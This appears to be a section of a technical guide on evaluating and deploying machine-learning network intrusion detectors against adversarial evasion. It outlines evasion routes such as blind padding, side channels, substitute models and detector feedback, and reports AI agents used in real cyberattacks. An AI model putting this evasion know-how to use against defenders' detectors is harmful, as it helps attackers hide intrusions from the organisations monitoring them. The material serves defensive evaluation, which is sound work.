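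Adaptive tests can still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that each attack has to be tuned to its defence. The defences came from general machine-learning conferences, so these results are weak evidence of how often intrusion detection defences fail, but attacks used to test those defences also need tuning.

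Some recent intrusion detection studies don't test their defences against an attacker who knows about them. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes two detectors for manipulated traffic and assumes that the attacker is unaware of them. *AMDS* (2026) does test against an attacker who knows the full architecture. Its defence combines disagreement between models, uncertainty and signs of unusual data. Under that attack, it kept 94.4% accuracy, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.2%. The evaluation used only two adaptive attack variants, and the paper doesn't claim a formal guarantee.

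### A test procedure

These invented results compare an undefended detector with a defended one. The adversarial training included the known attack but not the new one, and the adaptive attack targets whichever detector is being tested.

| Detector | FPR | Clean recall | Known attack | New attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Defended, default threshold | 1.5% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
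| Defended, threshold reset | 0.1% | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

A study that compared only the known attack at default thresholds would report that the defence raised recall by 50 points. At the same FPR, it adds 15 points against the new attack and 7 against the adaptive one, and it costs 3 points of clean recall. The following steps produce such a comparison:

1. Train both detectors on the same original traffic, with the same features and a similar amount of tuning. Include a version with extra unaltered or randomly altered malicious flows, because more training data could help on its own.
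2. Set each detector's threshold by the same rule, such as an FPR of 0.1% on clean benign validation traffic. Apply the rule to the complete system, including rejections, then keep the threshold fixed during all attacks.
3. Report clean recall, FPR and AUC-ROC for both detectors. Measure the FPR on later benign traffic and on benign flows with harmless changes too.
4. Leave whole groups of evasion methods out of adversarial training and test on them. Use a different substitute model or generator from the one that produced the training samples.
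5. Separately, leave out whole families of intrusions, such as port scans. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tried a rejection rule to catch such unseen families at an FPR of 1%. Average recall rose by 12.5 points for XGBoost but fell by 9.2 points for a random forest.
6. Repeat the tests with several seeds and report each result. In the same study, a transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four.
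7. Build an adaptive attack against the complete defence and tune it as carefully as the defence. For a retrained detector, use both old gradients and freshly computed ones.
8. Count a flow as detected only if the detector catches every altered version of it. Two attacks that each hide 30% of flows could together hide 60%.
9. Report the cost of training and running the defence. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, list retraining costs among the limits of adversarial training, and manual tuning and false positives among those of rejection.

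## Deciding about deployment from a measured drop

Benchmark scores, including recall under attack, are a poor basis for deciding whether to run a detector and what to let it do, because benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of malicious traffic than real networks do. Before deciding, the evaluator should convert recall and the false positive rate (FPR) into the number of missed attacks and alarms expected on an ordinary day.

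### One day on an invented network

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, 100 of them malicious. The detector runs at an FPR of 0.1%. An evasion attack that alters all 100 malicious flows lowers recall from 0.95 to 0.40.

| | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows detected | 95 | 40 |
| Malicious flows missed | 5 | 60 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
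| Total alarms | About 1,095 | About 1,040 |
| Precision | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| F1 on this network | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| F1 on a balanced benchmark | 0.97 | 0.57 |

Even before the attack, the detector raises 1,000 false alarms (0.1% of a million harmless flows) and only 95 true ones (95% of a hundred malicious flows), so more than nine in ten alarms are false. F1 is therefore low from the start, and the attack lowers it by only 9 points. On the balanced benchmark, the same loss of recall lowers F1 by 40 points. The operator cannot tell from either figure that missed attacks have risen from 5 to 60 a day.

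F1 can also be higher for the wrong detector. Suppose another detector has an FPR of 0.01% but detects only 40 of the 100 unaltered malicious flows. Its F1 is 0.33, twice that of the original detector on the same traffic. It raises 900 fewer false alarms a day but misses 55 more attacks. It is the better choice only if a missed attack does less harm than about 16 false alarms (900/55), and each organisation has to estimate that ratio for itself. The decision should therefore rest on the number of missed attacks, at a false-alarm load that analysts can handle.

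At five minutes per alarm, analysts need 91 hours to check 1,095 alarms, or about eleven eight-hour shifts. If they can check only half the alarms and pick them at random, they will find about 20 of the 100 attacks during an evasion attack. Checking the highest-scoring alarms first would normally help, but an evasion attack lowers the scores of malicious flows, so those that still raise an alarm may end up near the bottom of the queue.

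The operator may not notice the change, because the daily number of alarms falls by only 55. Even if false alarms were independent of each other, their number would vary with a standard deviation of about 32 a day, and changes in ordinary traffic would add to that variation.

### Missed flows and missed campaigns

A missed flow is not always a missed intrusion. One campaign can produce many flows, and a single alarm may be enough to expose it. If the detector catches each flow independently with probability r, the chance of at least one alarm in a campaign of n flows is

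1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a recall of 0.40 and 20 independent flows, the chance of detecting at least one flow is more than 99.9%. But flows from one campaign are rarely independent. The table compares independent flows with two other cases. The middle column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated outcomes, with a correlation of 0.5.

| Flows in the campaign | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | All detected or all missed |
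|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% | 40% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 40% |

A model with a per-flow recall of 0.40 may therefore catch nearly every large campaign or miss most of them. The evaluator can find out which by counting the campaigns in the attacked test set that raised at least one alarm.

The alarm also has to come in time, and somebody has to recognise it among many others. Campos notes that organisations often discover real intrusions only after weeks or months. An alarm on the last flow of a data theft counts as a detection but doesn't prevent the theft, so the evaluator should also report how long each campaign ran before its first alarm.

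### How much access real attackers have

The figure of 60 missed attacks assumes that every attacker can do what the experimenter did. Researchers disagree about how realistic that is.

The first reason to doubt that a measured drop would carry over to deployment is that attackers may have little access to the detector. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe the NIDS as one of the most protected parts of a network. If an organisation buys its detector from a vendor, even its own staff may know little about the model. Few of the published attacks they examined assumed conditions like those of a real network. elShehaby and Matrawy add that an attacker who could feed traffic to the detector and read its decisions could succeed by trial and error, without gradients.

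In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also examined web pages from a security company's operational deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

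This is good evidence that simple tricks work against a deployed learned detector. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses optimised attacks, because the sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. An optimised attack that made a page look clearly harmless would have kept it out of the sample. Incident databases have a similar gap, since a successful evasion raises no alarm and the victim may never learn how it happened. The team's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

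The opposing case is that an attacker can do without direct access. elShehaby and Matrawy, although sceptical, identify three routes that might work from outside, each with a drawback:

| Route | What the attacker does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blind changes | Adds 1 to 100 random bytes to packets, without any feedback | The changes can make the traffic easier to detect |
| Side channels | Infers the detector's behaviour from response times, processor use or dropped packets | The signals vary with network load, and collecting them takes prolonged access |
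| Substitute model | Trains a model on captured traffic and attacks that instead | The published attack assumes access to half of the target's training data |

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) propose the side-channel attack in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* and report that it evades detection with minimal interaction. But processor use is hard to observe without access to the machine, so an outsider would probably have to rely on timing and dropped packets. Ennaji et al. rate real-world feasibility as high for random and gradient-free methods, medium for substitute models and low for repeated queries, so they largely agree with the sceptics about queries.

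*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents NetMasquerade, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to make malicious traffic resemble benign traffic. The only feedback it needs is whether the target drops the malicious packets. An attacker can get this feedback from a detector that blocks traffic, but not from one that only sends alarms to analysts.

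A skilled attacker may need only a few hundred attempts to evade a detector. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, in which the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the contest showed them the result of every query, which an intrusion detector normally would not.

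Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks also tested the substitute-model route on network traffic, according to PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*. They built a detector for the traffic between malware and its controllers, using a published design and training data similar to that behind the company's production model. They then queried their own detector and adjusted the malicious samples until the samples evaded it. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the company's malware detection system as affected, but the description covers only an attack on the substitute. The researchers also knew that their training data resembled the production data, which an outsider could only guess.

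*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases of this kind, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics attacked a real or realistic system without malice, so it is unclear who would want to use the attack maliciously. None of this evidence documents a criminal using an optimised attack to evade a deployed NIDS based on machine learning.

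Whether attackers get feedback may matter more than whether they compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which concerns files rather than network traffic, suggests that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) regards blind changes, which need no feedback, as the most practical threat. An evaluation for deployment should therefore always include blind padding and delays. Gradient attacks remain useful as a stress test, but their success rate is a poor predictor of the model's performance in everyday use.

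### Faster and cheaper attacks

Part of the sceptics' argument is that attackers prefer the cheapest method that works, but automation is changing what each method costs. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes attackers using software designed for authorised security testing to probe all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. NCSC officials wrote that the attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses or attacks is novel. They expect good security practice to prevent nearly all of what they have seen.

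Rapid probing leaves many traces that defenders can follow. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC considers current tools easy to detect but warns that this could change if later tools prioritise stealth.

These accounts concern weaknesses in ordinary systems, not adversarial examples, so they aren't evidence that attackers now evade learned detectors with optimised changes. They do suggest that trial and error is becoming easier. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on. An agent could vary padding and delays in the same way if the network gave it feedback. But researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attacks still contained basic mistakes, such as poorly hidden activity.

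Repeated attempts help both the attacker and the defender. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts and the detector misses each with probability 0.6, at least one attempt will almost certainly go unnoticed, but the chance of at least one alarm is also 99.4%. The outcome then depends on how quickly somebody responds. Johnson reports a conference talk in which an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, where an AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. If the first alarm waits in a queue of a thousand until the next morning, the intrusion may succeed even though the detector caught it.

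Other analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new software for each intrusion. This makes recall on unfamiliar tools more important, but many benchmarks measure it badly.

The threat may also have grown since those incidents. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The NCSC had earlier judged it highly likely that skilled attackers would be using AI-enabled automation to help evade detection by 2027. Estimates of what attackers can do therefore need regular revision.

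### Weighting the measured success rate

The evaluator can combine the measured attack success rates with estimates of how often attackers have each kind of access. The rates should be measured on valid traffic, at the threshold the organisation intends to use. This table continues the example of 100 malicious flows a day, with invented estimates for low and high threat levels.

| Attacker's method | Share missed | Flows a day, low threat | Missed, low threat | Flows a day, high threat | Missed, high threat |
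|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 5% | 80 | 4.0 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Blind changes | 20% | 15 | 3.0 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Substitute model | 45% | 4 | 1.8 | 20 | 9.0 |
| Feedback from the detector | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 9.4 | 100 | 21.5 |

The detector would miss between 9 and 22 malicious flows a day, compared with 5 if no attacker disguised their traffic and 60 if every attacker had feedback. The estimates of access are guesses, but the organisation doesn't need better ones if it would make the same decision at both ends of the range. If the decision would differ, finding out more about likely attackers is probably more useful than running another attack algorithm.

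Attackers with better access may also do more damage. If a flow missed because of detector feedback does ten times as much harm as any other, such flows cause 41% of the harm at the low threat level, although they make up only 6% of the missed flows. A hospital or a bank might reasonably give these attackers much more weight than their share of missed flows.

### What the detector may block on its own

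An alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but blocking a flow may interrupt somebody's work. At an FPR of 0.1%, automatic blocking would cut off about 1,000 harmless flows a day on the invented network. Attackers would also learn from the blocking which of their changes had worked, so a success rate measured without that feedback would no longer apply.

Full automation would be premature for another reason. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that ideas for autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

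A sensible starting point is to let the learned detector raise alarms alone but block only when an independent detector agrees. Suppose the organisation already has a detector that catches 70 of the 100 malicious flows, also at an FPR of 0.1%, and that the two make independent errors. The results under attack would be:

| Rule | Malicious flows caught | Harmless flows affected |
|---|---|---|
| Existing detector alone | 70 | 1,000 |
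| Alarm if either detector flags the flow | 82 | About 2,000 |
| Block if both detectors flag the flow | 28 | About 1 |

Under attack, the learned detector adds 12 detections a day but also raises 1,000 more false alarms. Without an attack, it adds about 28 detections. These additions are a better basis for the deployment decision than the detector's own recall, because the organisation would still have its existing protection without the detector.

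The assumption that the two detectors are independent is doubtful. If the learned detector under attack catches only flows that the existing one also catches, it adds nothing. Unusual but harmless flows may also trigger both detectors, so combined blocking could interrupt many more than one harmless flow a day. The second detector should therefore use different evidence. For example, padding that changes a flow record has little effect on software that monitors programs on the targeted machine. Campos describes such host-based systems as effective for encrypted traffic and insider threats, although they use some of the machine's resources.

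Facebook's spam detection uses this design at scale. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues describe several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The outer layers stop high-volume attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay. An attacker has to get past all of the layers and can't easily tell which one detected the attack. A NIDS operator could also delay responses that aren't urgent, but delaying a block gives a fast intrusion more time.

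### A silent trial and planted attacks

Before analysts depend on the detector, the organisation should run it on live traffic, recording its alarms without acting on them. Because malicious flows are very rare, the share of flows that raise an alarm is close to the FPR. If the trial produces 5,000 alarms a day instead of 1,100, the FPR is about 0.5%, and the planned team can't handle the load. The trial should last long enough to include backups, software updates and other irregular traffic. Checking a random sample of alarms by hand would show which harmless activities cause most of them.

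A silent trial can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many malicious flows the network carried. To measure it, the organisation has to plant its own attacks. An authorised team runs harmless versions of real attacks from machines it controls and counts how many the detector catches. Some should be undisguised, some should include blind changes, and some should include changes computed on a substitute model, with separate results for each. The analysts shouldn't know which alarms come from tests, or they may treat them differently. The team also needs to keep the planted traffic out of retraining data unless that traffic is correctly labelled.

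Suppose the team plants 50 separate attacks a month, expects a recall of 0.90, and investigates after ten or more misses. If the detector is working as expected, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2.5% of months. If recall has fallen to 0.70, the rule will catch the drop in 96% of months. These figures require the attacks to be 50 separate campaigns, because the detector could miss 50 flows from one tool all together. The rule also doesn't test for evasion methods that the team never plants, so the team should update the planted attacks as new methods appear.

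### Conditions for withdrawal

The organisation should write down its conditions for withdrawing the detector before deployment, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. Each condition needs a number or an event, and a response:

- If a repeat test confirms that recall on planted attacks has fallen below the agreed level, the operator stops automatic blocking and returns to an earlier version or retrains the model.
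- If false alarms exceed what analysts can check for a week, the operator raises the threshold and measures recall again.
- If an outsider obtains the model or its training data, the operator replaces the success rate for limited access with the white-box rate and reconsiders whether the detector may block anything.
- If the detector no longer catches attacks that the other systems miss, the operator removes its alarms from the analysts' queue.

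An organisation can withdraw a detector from some uses and keep it for others. A detector that is too easy to evade to control a firewall may still raise useful alarms, and one that raises too many alarms may still keep records that help investigate an intrusion afterwards. The organisation should keep its independent detectors in place throughout, so that it can switch off the learned one the same day.
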